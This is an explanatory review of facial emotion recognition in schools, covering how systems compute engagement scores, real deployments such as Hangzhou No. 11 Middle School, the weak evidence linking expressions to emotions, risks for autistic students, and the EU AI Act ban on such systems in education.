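# Facial Emotion Recognition in Education: Privacy, Consent and Demographic Bias

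## What facial emotion recognition is and how it is used in education

Facial emotion recognition (FER) is software that assigns an emotion, or a related mental state such as boredom or confusion, to a person from images of their face. In education, the images are of students and come from a classroom camera or a webcam. The output is a label, chart or number, which usually goes to a teacher. *AI-based facial emotion recognition solutions for education* (Yamamoto Ravenor, 2023) likens FER to a magnifying glass joined to a translator, because it enlarges details of the face and then converts them from measurements into words. Most of the argument about the technology concerns the conversion into words.

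Researchers worked on such tools long before schools could buy them. McStay, in *Automated empathy in education*, dates the first technical attempts to gauge emotion to the 1800s and the theory behind computer-based attempts to the 1970s, when Manfred Clynes argued that emotion obeys physical laws which a computer could reproduce. In 2001 Rosalind Picard, who coined the term "affective computing", and her colleagues described a "learning companion" that would watch a child and respond to the child's emotional state. In the 2010s Sidney D'Mello's Affective AutoTutor combined facial expression with body movement and the way a learner used the program. Supporters of FER in schools argue mostly that one teacher cannot follow thirty or forty faces at once and may see none in an online lesson. Critics doubt that a face shows what a student feels and object on grounds of privacy, consent and unequal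 accuracy. EU law has banned most uses in education since February 2025, while other jurisdictions restrict, tolerate or encourage them.

### From a video frame to a score

Facial emotion recognition products follow much the same steps. *Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps, with formulas, for a system that covers a whole class from several cameras. The researchers tried it with a total of 385 students at a primary, a secondary and a high school in a Vietnamese city. The following example shows what each step does, using standard operations and made-up numbers for an invented student, Mai, who is fourteen and frowning at a maths problem.

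Suppose a camera at the front of a classroom captures 25 frames a second, and in one frame the face of Mai, a student four rows back, is about 60 pixels wide. A face detector marks rectangles that might contain a face and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Mai's face scores 0.94, and a schoolbag on the next chair scores 0.31. This system discards everything below 0.5, so it ignores the bag. It also leaves out any student whose face the detector misses because a hand covers the mouth or the head is down. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a missing face counts as no data or as inattention.

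Alignment puts every face in the same position. The software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, calculates that Mai's head tilts by 12 degrees, and rotates the picture to correct the tilt. It then crops the picture and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the next stage needs, although this adds no detail to a 60-pixel face.

Then the software reduces the picture to features. Some systems code muscle movements using the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions into numbered units, such as unit 4 for a lowered brow and unit 12 for a raised lip corner. Mai's frame would be coded as a strong unit 4 and little else, and a trained person can check that against the picture. Nguyen and colleagues instead use a convolutional neural network, a stack of filters trained on labelled faces.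 Such a network typically turns the crop into a few hundred numbers whose individual meanings are unknown.

A classifier gives every emotion on its list a raw score z, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / (sum of exp(z) over all emotions)

Mai's highest raw scores are 2.0 for neutral and 1.8 for anger, which become 0.37 and 0.30. The 0.30 expresses how closely the crop resembles training pictures labelled "anger", not a 30% probability that she is angry. "Concentrating" is not one of the seven labels, and their probabilities must add up to one, so the model has to score her frown under the labels it has. Yamamoto Ravenor points out that a furrowed brow can accompany concentration, confusion or anger, or just be habitual for that person.

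Values from a single frame are noisy, so the software averages them over time. A common method is the exponential moving average, in which the new value is α times the old value plus (1 − α) times the value from the current frame. With α at 0.8, if Mai's running value for anger is 0.10 and the current frame gives 0.30, the running value rises to 0.14.

Finally, the software calculates an engagement score, a number meant to show how attentive or involved a student is. The designer gives each emotion a weight, and the software multiplies each emotion's running value by its weight and adds the results.

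| Emotion | Raw score | Probability in this frame | Running value before | Running value after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.634 | 0.60 |
| Anger | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.20 |
| Sadness | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.052 | 0.30 |
| Fear | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| Disgust | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| Surprise | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.80 |
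| Happiness | −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.086 | 0.90 |

Mai's total falls from 0.58 to 0.55. This invented product averages it with the share of the last minute she spent facing the board, which is 43% because she was writing, so her engagement score drops from 51 to 49 out of 100. The vendor has set the alert at 50, so an amber mark appears beside her name on the teacher's screen. If the vendor had given neutral a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.60, she would have scored 51 and no mark would have appeared, and no one can tell from the video which weight is right.

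Nguyen and colleagues carry out the last steps for the class as a whole. They measure how often each emotion appears in a window of time, such as one minute, counting confident classifications more heavily. They multiply these frequencies by weights, subtract a penalty when the score has fluctuated, smooth the result and count later minutes more than earlier ones. The final score lies between 0 and 1. The class is rated "disengaged" up to 0.58, "passive" up to 0.61, "attentive" up to 0.64 and "active" above that, so the lowest and highest ratings are only 0.06 apart.

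Their starting weights were 0.8 to 0.9 for anger, fear and disgust, 0.6 to 0.7 for happiness and surprise, and 0.5 for neutral, on the reasoning that negative emotions impede learning most. A computer search then tuned the values within that reasoning. But a high score on this scale means an engaged class, so with the starting weights, a room of angry faces would score higher than a room of happy ones unless a later step reverses the scale.

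The reported 88% accuracy is the system's rate of agreement with reference labels, the answers used to mark its output right or wrong. Three annotators supplied these labels by judging five-minute stretches of video. They counted a stretch as active when more than 60% of the visible students were doing things like speaking, raising hands or working in groups. The 88% therefore measures how well emotion readings reproduce a judgement about behaviour that anyone in the room could observe, and is only weak evidence of what the students felt.

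### Identity, behaviour and mental state

Vendors often sell a single classroom product that identifies students, counts their visible actions and infers what they are thinking or feeling. Whoever approves a system should assess each function separately, because a school may be able to turn one off and keep another, and because evidence that a system can recognise a student does not show that it can detect boredom.

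Face recognition identifies a person from their face. In the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence is watching China’s students*, a student in Xi'an describes face scanners that control her dormitory door and register her attendance, and separate cameras above the blackboard that monitor attentiveness. The scanners fail when she wears different glasses, an annoying error but one she can easily prove because she knows her own identity.

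A system can count students' behaviour without identifying them or inferring their emotions. In *Intelligent Student Behavior Analysis System For Real Classrooms*, Zheng, Jiang and Shen collected recordings from thirty schools, marked every instance of hand-raising, standing and sleeping with a box, and trained a detector on the boxes. Nanjing University's new classroom system produced similar figures. A screenshot in China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) shows one lecture hall with 159 students expected, 95 present and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63%, or 88 raised heads, which anyone with the video could recount. Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reports that several Chinese universities record raised heads, attendance and how full the front rows are. After a public dispute, Nanjing University announced on 4 November 2026 that its system no longer counts raised heads and does not recognise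 faces without authorisation.

Labelling a count of visible behaviour as a mental state is an inference. A head on a desk is visible, but calling the student asleep requires a small inference, and calling the student bored requires a much larger one. The human rights organisation Article 19 (2021) describes the Class Care System, made by the Chinese company Hanwang Education, which photographs the class once a second and classifies each student as listening, answering questions, writing, interacting or sleeping. The teacher's app then showed one boy as "focused" for 94% of his English lessons but with low participation, because he had answered only one question in a week.

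"Engagement" is ambiguous in the same way. Yamamoto Ravenor separates behavioural engagement (being present, attentive and taking part) from emotional engagement (interest, enjoyment) and cognitive engagement (a willingness to go beyond what the course requires). A camera can pick up signs of behavioural engagement, but the student may be taking part only for the grade, and Yamamoto Ravenor argues that no machine can tell whether that is the case.

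A system that reports on individual students, rather than class averages, has to identify them through face recognition, a seating plan or a login. NEC (2021) pitched a platform that would combine face recognition with readings of emotion and attention and pass the results to teachers, parents and "content providers". The pitch is not evidence that any school bought the platform, but it shows that a vendor may expect the results to reach people well outside the classroom.

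### Where the cameras are and who sees the output

Fixed classroom cameras record everyone in the room, and their output reaches the widest audience. Hanwang sends its weekly scores to parents as well as teachers. Meezao, another company in Article 19's survey, scans preschoolers' faces more than a thousand times a day and reports to both groups. Managers may also receive the output. Peking University's *University of Science and Technology of China's Smart Education Analysis System* describes a university that extracts data from classroom video to evaluate teaching. Taigusys Computing's display, also in Article 19's survey, combines expression, behaviour and marks to sort students into types. One type is the "falsely earnest" student, who listens attentively but gets bad grades.

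In online lessons, each student's webcam captures a single face, larger and better lit than in a classroom, and the login identifies the student. The Chinese tutoring company TAL shows teachers readings of concentration, doubt, happiness and closed eyes during the lesson and sends parents a report afterwards. *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* (Jie and Li, 2026) describes a system that combines the image with audio and text, notifies the instructor and offers the student personalised recommendations. It produces a reading in about 150 milliseconds.

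Emotion recognition in learning apps runs while the student studies alone, and the app can act on the output before a teacher sees it. In *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, Luján-Mora (2025) built emotion detection into Moodle, a widely used learning platform, and ran it on students' own phones, tablets and laptops so that the sensitive data did not have to go to a central server.

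Remote proctoring means supervising an exam through the student's webcam. The software typically flags events for an instructor or exam provider to review, such as a second face in the picture or the student looking away from the screen. Much of this is checking identity and counting behaviours, but it becomes emotion recognition if the product also infers stress or nervousness from the face. Buyers should ask the vendor whether it does, because a wrong output can lead to an accusation of cheating.

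Research studies use the same equipment under different conditions. Researchers usually keep the recordings, human annotators review them, and participants or their guardians have agreed in advance. A result from such a study does not automatically apply to a school where none of these conditions hold.

### Documented deployments

The best-known case is Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China. In May 2018 it unveiled a "smart classroom behaviour management system" that it had developed with Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. According to Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom*, the system distinguished six behaviours (reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising hands and lying on the desk) and seven expressions (neutral, happy, sad, disappointed, angry, scared and surprised). Other accounts differ on the expressions. Reuters'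 *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* (2018) mentions befuddlement, and Article 19 lists disgust instead of disappointment.

Article 19 gives the fullest description of the output. The cameras scanned faces every 30 seconds, and a monitor near the teacher's desk showed an A, B or C for each student. Twenty minutes into the lesson, the teacher received a notice listing inattentive students, which disappeared after three minutes. Monitors in the hallways showed how many students were making "sour faces". Yet the school maintained that only resting the head on the desk counted against a student, and that doing it enough led to a C. If so, the expression readings, which made headlines around the world, may have contributed little to a student's grade.

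Engadget's *Chinese school uses facial recognition to make kids pay attention* reported that the trial covered a single classroom and that the rest of the school would follow by the summer. According to Article 19, the school said it tested the system on two tenth-grade classes. After a month, the vice-principal told the press that students had begun to accept the monitoring and were behaving better. A student told Sixth Tone that classmates no longer dared to nap or yawn in lessons and slept through the breaks instead. By early 2019, the school had stopped evaluating expressions and marked students down only for lying on the desk. According to some later accounts that Article 19 collected, the system was removed altogether.

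Students use 4 Little Trees, made by the Hong Kong company Find Solution AI, at home. The company's founder, former teacher Viola Lam, launched it in 2017 so that teachers could tell when a student was struggling before the exam results came in. According to CNN (2021), the software uses the student's own camera to measure points on the face during tests and homework, and identifies emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It also records marks and answering times, forecasts grades and reports to the teacher. Lam said that it stores facial muscle data but no video. The number of Hong Kong schools using it grew from 34 to 83 between early 2020 and early 2021, and it cost $10 to $49 per student per course. Lam also told CNN that the software was 85% accurate and that exam results improved by 10%. Both figures come from the seller, and CNN does not explain what counted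 as a correct identification or which students formed the comparison group.

Intel's classroom research combined more signals, which McStay lists as appearance (facial landmarks and the pose of the head and upper body), the student's use of keyboard and mouse, and the time taken to act. According to Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022), Intel tested the system in a physical classroom, then worked with Classroom Technologies to try it in online lessons through Class, a product that runs on top of Zoom. The system was meant to tell teachers when students were bored, distracted or confused. For the training data, Intel recorded real lessons on laptops with 3D cameras and hired psychologists to label the emotions in the video. It kept only the data on which at least two of three psychologists agreed, which excluded ambiguous expressions that students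 will still make in class. An Intel researcher told Protocol that the team had judged its models by how far a teacher could trust them, rather than by whether they matched the students' actual emotions. Intel called the partnership a proof of concept and had no near-term plans for a product.

The clearest recent example is EmoSense, which researchers at Singapore's National Institute of Education are developing. It targets curiosity, confusion, boredom and other emotions that arise from learning itself. Unlike the Hangzhou system, it combines facial analysis with the student's own report. In June 2026 NTU Singapore's *Local AI Technology Makes Student Emotions Visible, Helping Teachers Refine Teaching Strategies* (2026) announced that more than 50 pupils aged 10 to 15 had taken part in off-site trials and that a pilot in a secondary school science laboratory would follow in July. Students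 get a personal report and, according to SingTeach, the institute's magazine, can affirm the emotion the software has determined. Teachers get class-level trends, but the same announcement suggests they might identify individual students who repeatedly report anxiety or frustration. A school considering such a tool should ask whether teachers can see individual students' data.

### How widespread the systems are

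There are few reliable counts of how many schools use facial emotion recognition. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published in November 2026, cites reports of face recognition in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia, and adds that no systematic global record exists. Those figures cover face recognition and don't show how many schools infer emotions. Nanjing's installation is better documented. China Digital Times, drawing partly on public bid documents, puts its size at 113 classrooms and lecture halls and its cost at 31 million yuan, but the functions it lists are mainly detecting faces, posture and movement and flagging "sensitive words".

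Article 19's January 2021 survey is still the main source on emotion recognition in China. It found eleven companies offering such products to schools or families. Hanwang supplied at least seven schools at the end of 2017. New Oriental had installed its "dual teacher" system, which includes an emotion-reading component, in more than 600 classrooms in 30 cities. These figures count installations, and a school that has the product may never use the emotion function. Lenovo had contracts with more than a dozen provinces, but it sells emotion recognition as a separate module, and Article 19 could not establish how many schools had it.

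## Checking whether a face shows what the product claims

A vendor that promises to detect bored or confused students is claiming that the software reads the expression correctly, that the expression indicates the emotion, and that the emotion indicates something about learning or attention. When Mai, the invented student, frowned at a maths problem, the software may well have detected correctly that her brow was lowered. Whether a lowered brow means anger depends on how people use their faces, which better software cannot change. Even if she was angry, she may still have been close to solving the problem.

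Each claim needs its own evidence. Vendors often quote a single accuracy figure, such as the 85% for 4 Little Trees, but a high score for reading expressions is not evidence for the other two claims. A buyer should therefore first ask what the vendor compared the output with to get its figure.

### Reading the expression

*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces and emotion, covers programs that code facial muscle movements with the Facial Action Coding System. These programs agree with expert human coders more than 90% of the time when people face the camera in good light with nothing covering the face. Agreement reaches about 99% when the training and test pictures also come from the same database.

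Facial movements are harder to detect in everyday pictures than in laboratory ones. In a 2017 competition, 38 programs trained on a million images were less than 83% accurate on everyday pictures, and their F1 scores were below 0.65. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported movements that are real with the share of real movements that the program reports. It is more informative than accuracy here because most muscles are at rest in most pictures, so a program can be right most of the time by reporting nothing. A classroom camera that captures a student's face at 60 pixels wide produces pictures more like those in the competition than those taken in a laboratory.

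Faces also differ at rest. *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-enabled Classrooms* (Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, 2016) notes that some students' eyebrows look raised even when their expression is neutral. It cites a study in which a program agreed reasonably well with human coders after the researchers corrected for such differences. A school can ask whether the product records a neutral baseline for each student.

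Many products go straight from picture to emotion word without identifying muscle movements, which makes it easy to mistake a test of how well they label expressions for a test of whether they detect feelings. Salloum, Alomari and colleagues, in *Emotion recognition for enhanced learning* (2025), trained a network mainly on FER2013, a public collection of 35,887 greyscale faces, each 48 pixels square and labelled with one of seven emotions. They held back a fifth of the pictures for testing, reported 95% accuracy and called the model suitable for real-time use in education. That figure is how often the network reproduced the labels on photographs. The test did not measure what the people in them felt, and it was not carried out in a lesson.

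Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to school conditions in *Enhancing real-time facial emotion recognition in classrooms via Attention-ResNet optimization*. They built a dataset from real classrooms, and their model reached an F1 score of 0.861 on it. This is good evidence that software can work with classroom images, but it does not show whether the labels match the students' feelings.

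### From the expression to the emotion

*The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) points out that developers of several automatic tools have assumed that facial expressions correspond to feelings, which psychologists still dispute. Some psychologists think emotions are inborn and each has its own expression. Others think emotions are socially constructed and a facial movement need not have a fixed meaning.

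Barrett and colleagues tested the first view on the six most studied emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked how often people who feel an emotion make the expected expression (reliability) and how rarely that expression appears when the emotion is absent (specificity). A product that infers emotions from faces needs expressions to be both reliable and specific.

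On reliability, a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people made the expected expression in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the strength of the emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. There was little to summarise on specificity, because most studies do not report how often the expression appears without the emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that angry people scowl about 25% of the time, that they also cry, smile or gasp, and that people scowl when they are not angry.

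An example with invented numbers shows why the false positive rate matters. Suppose a system identifies every expression correctly and checks students' faces 1,000 times. Students are angry in 40 of these moments and scowl in a quarter of them, so the system detects 10 angry scowls and misses 30 moments of anger. If students also scowl in 5% of the other 960 moments, perhaps because they are concentrating or cannot see the board, it detects 48 more scowls. Only 10 of the 58 scowls, or 17%, come from angry students. If students scowl in just 1% of the other moments, the share rises to about half. A vendor that cannot give the false positive rate therefore cannot say how likely an alert is to be correct.

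Facial expressions also depend on the situation. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners and which many people take as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. In a classroom, a student who smiles may be enjoying the lesson or may have caught a friend's eye.

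Evidence on how emotional expressions differ across cultures is limited. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea did not match photographs of faces with the same emotions as Paul Ekman had. They read the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as anger or a threat. A quick raise of the eyebrows, which shares movements with the standard "surprise" face, means "yes" in Samoa and is an impolite greeting between adults in Japan. But Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotions. Nobody has shown that the expressions are universal or measured how far they vary.

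Later work has confirmed the numbers, but researchers still disagree about what they mean. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones. They also found a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same results. It calls the association substantial because it is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in social psychology and personality research.

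The two sides judge the evidence by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable compared with other findings in psychology, and a vendor may fairly cite it as evidence that faces carry information about emotion, which Barrett and colleagues do not deny. But squaring the correlation shows that the strength of an expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how strongly people say they feel. That is enough to support a theory, but far too little for a teacher to tell what one student is feeling. EU lawmakers cited such doubts when they banned most uses of emotion recognition in education.

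### The emotions that matter in lessons

Defenders of the technology can reply that anger and fear are the wrong emotions to test. Bosch and colleagues cite a summary of 24 studies in which the six classic emotions were rare during 30- to 90-minute learning sessions with technology, while engagement, boredom, confusion, frustration, happiness, curiosity and anxiety were much more frequent. A furrowed brow may be a useful sign of confusion even if a scowl is a poor sign of anger. Barrett and colleagues believe their conclusions extend to other emotions, but acknowledge that far fewer studies of those emotions exist.

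McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues (2007), in *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments*, looked for facial signs of learners' emotions. They filmed 28 undergraduates for 32 minutes each while AutoTutor, a computer tutor, taught them about computers. Two people then coded the muscle movements in 212 short clips without knowing which emotion other judges had assigned to each clip. A statistical model used these movements to pick the right state out of five 49% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. The clips were favourable to the model because they came from moments when someone had noticed an emotion and two trained judges agreed on what it was.

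Bosch and colleagues took on a harder task, filming up to thirty students at a time in a school computer lab as they played a physics game, moved about and talked to each other. They tested their detectors on students whose data they had not used for training and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment with the state being detected than to a random moment without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. On kappa, the measure McDaniel and colleagues used, chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

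| State | Typical facial movements | Kappa, McDaniel and colleagues | AUC, Bosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delight | Smile, parted lips, dropped jaw | 0.65 | 0.867 |
| Confusion | Lowered brow, tightened eyelids | 0.41 | 0.649 |
| Boredom | None; looks like a neutral face | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| Frustration | Slight smile | −0.07 | 0.631 |

The detectors in both studies were best at recognising delight, which a teacher can usually notice without software. For boredom, which vendors advertise most, the classroom detector would rank a bored moment above one without boredom 61% of the time. It did much better on off-task behaviour (81.6%), which a teacher can see. Every result was above chance, even in a noisy room, and accuracy fell by less than 2% when the researchers tested on different days or at different times of day. This is evidence that the face carries some information about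 learning, but much too little to judge an individual student.

Bosch and colleagues cite a study in which people smiled in 10% of cases when they acted frustrated and in 90% when they really were. A system trained on the acted expressions would mark most of the people who really were frustrated as happy.

Combining facial expressions with other signals can help. Bosch and colleagues describe an early system that used facial movements, posture and data from the learning program to tell interest from lack of interest with 87% accuracy (chance was 52%). Another system added sensors in the chair and mouse and on the skin, and predicted with 79% accuracy when users would report frustration (chance was 58%). Both were laboratory studies. *Detecting Student Emotions in Computer-Enabled Classrooms* describes a model used in a school computer lab that combined video with learning analytics, which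 are records of what students do in the program, and could give a reading 98% of the time. *Facial expression recognition reveals students' engagement in online class* reports that Goldberg and colleagues combined gaze, head position and expression in ordinary face-to-face lessons and found strong correlations with observers' ratings.

If a product combines video with other signals, the school should ask how accurate it is with the camera off. If wrong answers, long pauses and requests for help predict confusion nearly as well on their own, the school can get most of the benefit without filming anyone.

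The best practical argument for using emotion recognition comes from large classes. Nguyen and colleagues cite research suggesting that in classes of more than thirty, teachers often cannot perceive the emotions of over 60% of students at once. A weak signal may be better than none, especially for a whole class, because averaging partly cancels random errors about individuals. But averaging does not cancel errors that all point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues note that a silent, highly focused class can look just like a passive one, and an average over fifty such faces would repeat the mistake. They recommend using their readings to manage the whole class, not individual students.

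### Where the reference labels come from

An accuracy figure can mean no more than the reference labels behind it, which come from actors, observers or the students themselves.

Pictures of actors are labelled with the emotion each actor was told to show. This makes labelling easy, but people who pose an emotion make the textbook expression more often than people who feel it. One program that Bosch and colleagues describe detected muscle movements with 90.1% accuracy in posed expressions and 79.9% in spontaneous ones. According to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, Barrett's group found that professional actors portrayed the same emotion with many different expressions, and that similar expressions did not reliably stand for the same emotion.

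Observers can label emotions in real lessons, but they often judge from the same faces as the software. Nguyen and colleagues had their software propose an emotion for each face, and educational psychologists then reviewed the proposals. The psychologists looked for a Duchenne smile to confirm happiness and relied partly on a downturned mouth to check for sadness. They were therefore assuming that expressions show emotions, so the resulting 84.3% accuracy cannot test that assumption. Reviewers who see the software's answer first may also be inclined to accept it. The reviewers agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.82), which shows that they applied the rules consistently, but no one compared their labels with what the students said they felt.

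Self-report is the only one of the three that comes from the person who has the feeling, but Barrett and colleagues note that people may be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. Self-reports are also infrequent. In *E3Sense* (2026), a study of sensors worn on the head, participants rated their engagement after each video, in five segments of roughly two and a half minutes, to avoid interrupting the viewing. Ratings like these cannot confirm a score that changes every few seconds. *EduGage* (2026), which used wearable sensors, asked learners how hard it had been to keep their attention on the preceding stretch of video. It warns that sensor readings should not be expected to match self-reports perfectly, because engagement is partly hidden and self-reports do not measure it objectively either.

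Students, their peers and trained judges disagree about a student's emotional state more than most buyers would guess. McDaniel and colleagues had each student, a fellow student and two trained judges watch a recording of the student and name the student's state every 20 seconds.

| Who was compared | Kappa every 20 seconds | Kappa at moments the judges chose |
|---|---|---|
| Student and fellow student | 0.06 | 0.12 |
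| Student and trained judges | 0.11 and 0.13 | 0.31 and 0.24 |
| The two trained judges | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The trained judges agreed with each other much more than with the student, so agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right. The gap between the columns also matters, because a study that keeps only the clear moments will get cleaner labels and better results than a product that has to give a reading all the time.

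A system's reported accuracy can depend heavily on whether it is checked against observers' labels or students' own reports. Suppose observers label students as bored or not bored, and their labels match the students' reports 60% of the time. A vendor whose system matches the observers 90% of the time could advertise 90% accuracy, but the system would match the students' reports only 50% to 70% of the time. The figure would be 50% if the system disagreed with the observers only where their labels matched the students' reports, and 70% if it disagreed only where they didn't.

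Accuracy is also misleadingly high when a state is rare. In McDaniel and colleagues' study, judges reported boredom at an average of 16.7% of the 20-second checks. A program that never reported boredom would be about 83% accurate but useless for detecting it. A school should ask who supplied the labels, whether they saw the software's output first, how well their labels matched students' own reports, and what the false positive rate is for each state.

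### From the emotion to learning

Even if a system correctly detects that a student is confused, it is not obvious that the teacher should step in. McDaniel and colleagues cite earlier work with AutoTutor in which boredom was associated with learning less, and confusion and absorption in the task with learning more. A teacher who responds to every confusion alert may interrupt students who are making progress. *Multimodal Performance Prediction in Online Learning Using Bi-LSTM and Mixture of Experts* (2026) adds that the relationship between emotion and learning depends on the emotion, how long it lasts and the setting.

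The weights in engagement scores hide this problem. Nguyen and colleagues concede that treating negative emotions as disengagement is too simple, since anger or sadness may reflect productive struggle with a hard problem. Their paper also gives two contradictory lists of thresholds. A class scoring above 0.64 is "active" in the first list and "disengaged" in the second, which fits better with the weights because they make angry faces raise the score. A school that installed the system with the wrong list would label its unhappiest classes "active", and the 88% accuracy figure would not reveal the error.

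The best way to test whether emotion readings improve learning is to give similar students the same teaching with and without the readings, then measure learning by something other than faces. Supporters such as Joshi et al. (2019) cite earlier studies to argue that computer tutors work better when they adapt to students' emotions. Recent trials give that claim limited support.

The most impressive numbers come from Hebei Open University in China. In *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, Jie and Li report 93.3% accuracy in recognising emotions, about three times as much interaction between students in a 30-minute period, and a 9.97% improvement in performance. The abstract does not give the number of students, describe a comparison group, explain who supplied the emotion labels or define "performance". If performance means marks, the gain could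 take a student from 70 to about 77, or to about 80 if the figure is in percentage points. The system's speech and text analysis or its personal recommendations, which don't need a camera, might also have helped. The results justify asking for the full data, but they do not show that reading faces raised anyone's marks.

Nguyen and colleagues' trial in Vietnam included 385 students but had no comparison group and did not measure learning outcomes. It reported satisfaction instead. Students, whom the system observed, were the least satisfied, at 4.3 out of 5, and administrators were the most satisfied, at 4.8. The researchers say their findings show perceived usefulness, not a causal effect.

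*Feeling and Thinking While Reading*, a conference paper from April 2026, has the strongest design. Sixty undergraduates read scientific texts online and were randomly assigned to receive detailed feedback, either alone or with comments on their emotions from an automated facial recognition tool. The groups did not differ significantly on a multiple-choice test, but students who received the emotional comments added more elaborations of their own in writing tasks. This is modest evidence of a benefit for one kind of learning. A trial with about thirty students per group can easily miss a small effect on test scores. The trial also doesn't show whether the tool had to identify emotions correctly, since any personal remark about feelings might prompt students to write more. A third group given randomly chosen emotional comments would help test this.

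*MathBuddy* (2025) compared a maths tutor with its emotion awareness switched on and off. Positive expressions lasted 1.14 seconds with it on and 0.93 seconds with it off (p = 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). The paper takes this to mean that participants felt positive for longer, but also warns that a smile can reflect sarcasm or frustration. The difference is weak evidence even of better mood, and it does not show whether participants got better at maths.

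Other studies use the software's readings as their result. In *Analysis of the Emotional State of Students Based on Cognitive Technologies*, Hlazunova, Kravchenko and colleagues (2026) ran MorphCast, a commercial emotion-reading tool, on 41 Ukrainian undergraduates during a live online lecture that included a presentation, a discussion and a demonstration. This design can show that the readings change with the format, but showing that learning also changes would require a separate measure. Salloum and colleagues acknowledge that evidence over longer periods is even scarcer.

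Researchers may still have good reasons to keep using these tools. In *Affective Computing in Education*, Banzon (2026) argues that facial data give studies of teaching and learning finer detail, but that ethical concerns make some of the same tools inappropriate in real schools.

### Autistic students

Many engagement scores use eye contact and facial expression, and clinicians count unusual patterns in both among the signs of autism. An autistic student may listen closely while looking at the floor, or enjoy a lesson without smiling, and a system trained on other students' faces may score this as inattention or indifference. Some autistic students also practise the expressions others expect, and the software then measures their effort to fit in rather than their engagement.

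There is little direct evidence on how often classroom systems make such errors. Barrett and colleagues' figures on how people show emotion come mostly from healthy adults, so the average of 22% may not hold for autistic students. Their remarks on autism are about how autistic people read other people's faces, and they note that training in this skill transfers poorly to real life. A vendor that cites research on this skill has not shown that its software can recognize emotion in an autistic student's face.

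A system that is always right about 29 students in a class of 30 and always wrong about the other is still 97% accurate, so a school should not rely on overall accuracy. It should ask for separate results for autistic students, measured against a baseline for each student and checked against the students' own reports where they can give them. Excluding autistic students from the system would not fully solve the problem, because some are undiagnosed and the school does not know who they are.

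## Deciding whether the EU ban applies

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It has no exception for systems whose benefits outweigh their harms, so a school should determine whether the ban applies before it works on consent forms or accuracy tests.

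The EU ban applies when someone markets, puts into service or uses a system that infers emotions from biometric data and is for an education institution. It does not apply if the system is for a medical or safety reason.

The most detailed help with these questions is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation. The Commission, which is the EU's executive, also warns that its examples do not replace an assessment of each case. But national authorities are likely to start from them. Several come in pairs that differ in one detail:

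| Situation | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Language app | A learner chooses it privately | A school requires it |
| Online exam | Software tracks where the student looks | It also detects anxiety |
| Online lecture | Software detects students talking to each other by phone | It also detects interest or anxiety |
| Role-play for trainee actors or teachers | The results are only for practice | The results can affect a grade or certificate |
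| Student support | A tool assists an autistic student | A tool measures students' wellbeing or motivation |

### The reasons for the ban

Lawmakers give two reasons for this ban in Recital 44 of the AI Act, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that set out the reasons for it. The scientific reason is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is not consistent, so the systems suffer from "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues named the same three shortcomings in their review, which the Commission cites in a footnote. The other reason is the imbalance of power. Students and workers depend on the institution that would be watching them, and an intrusive system could lead to unfair treatment that they are in a poor position to resist.

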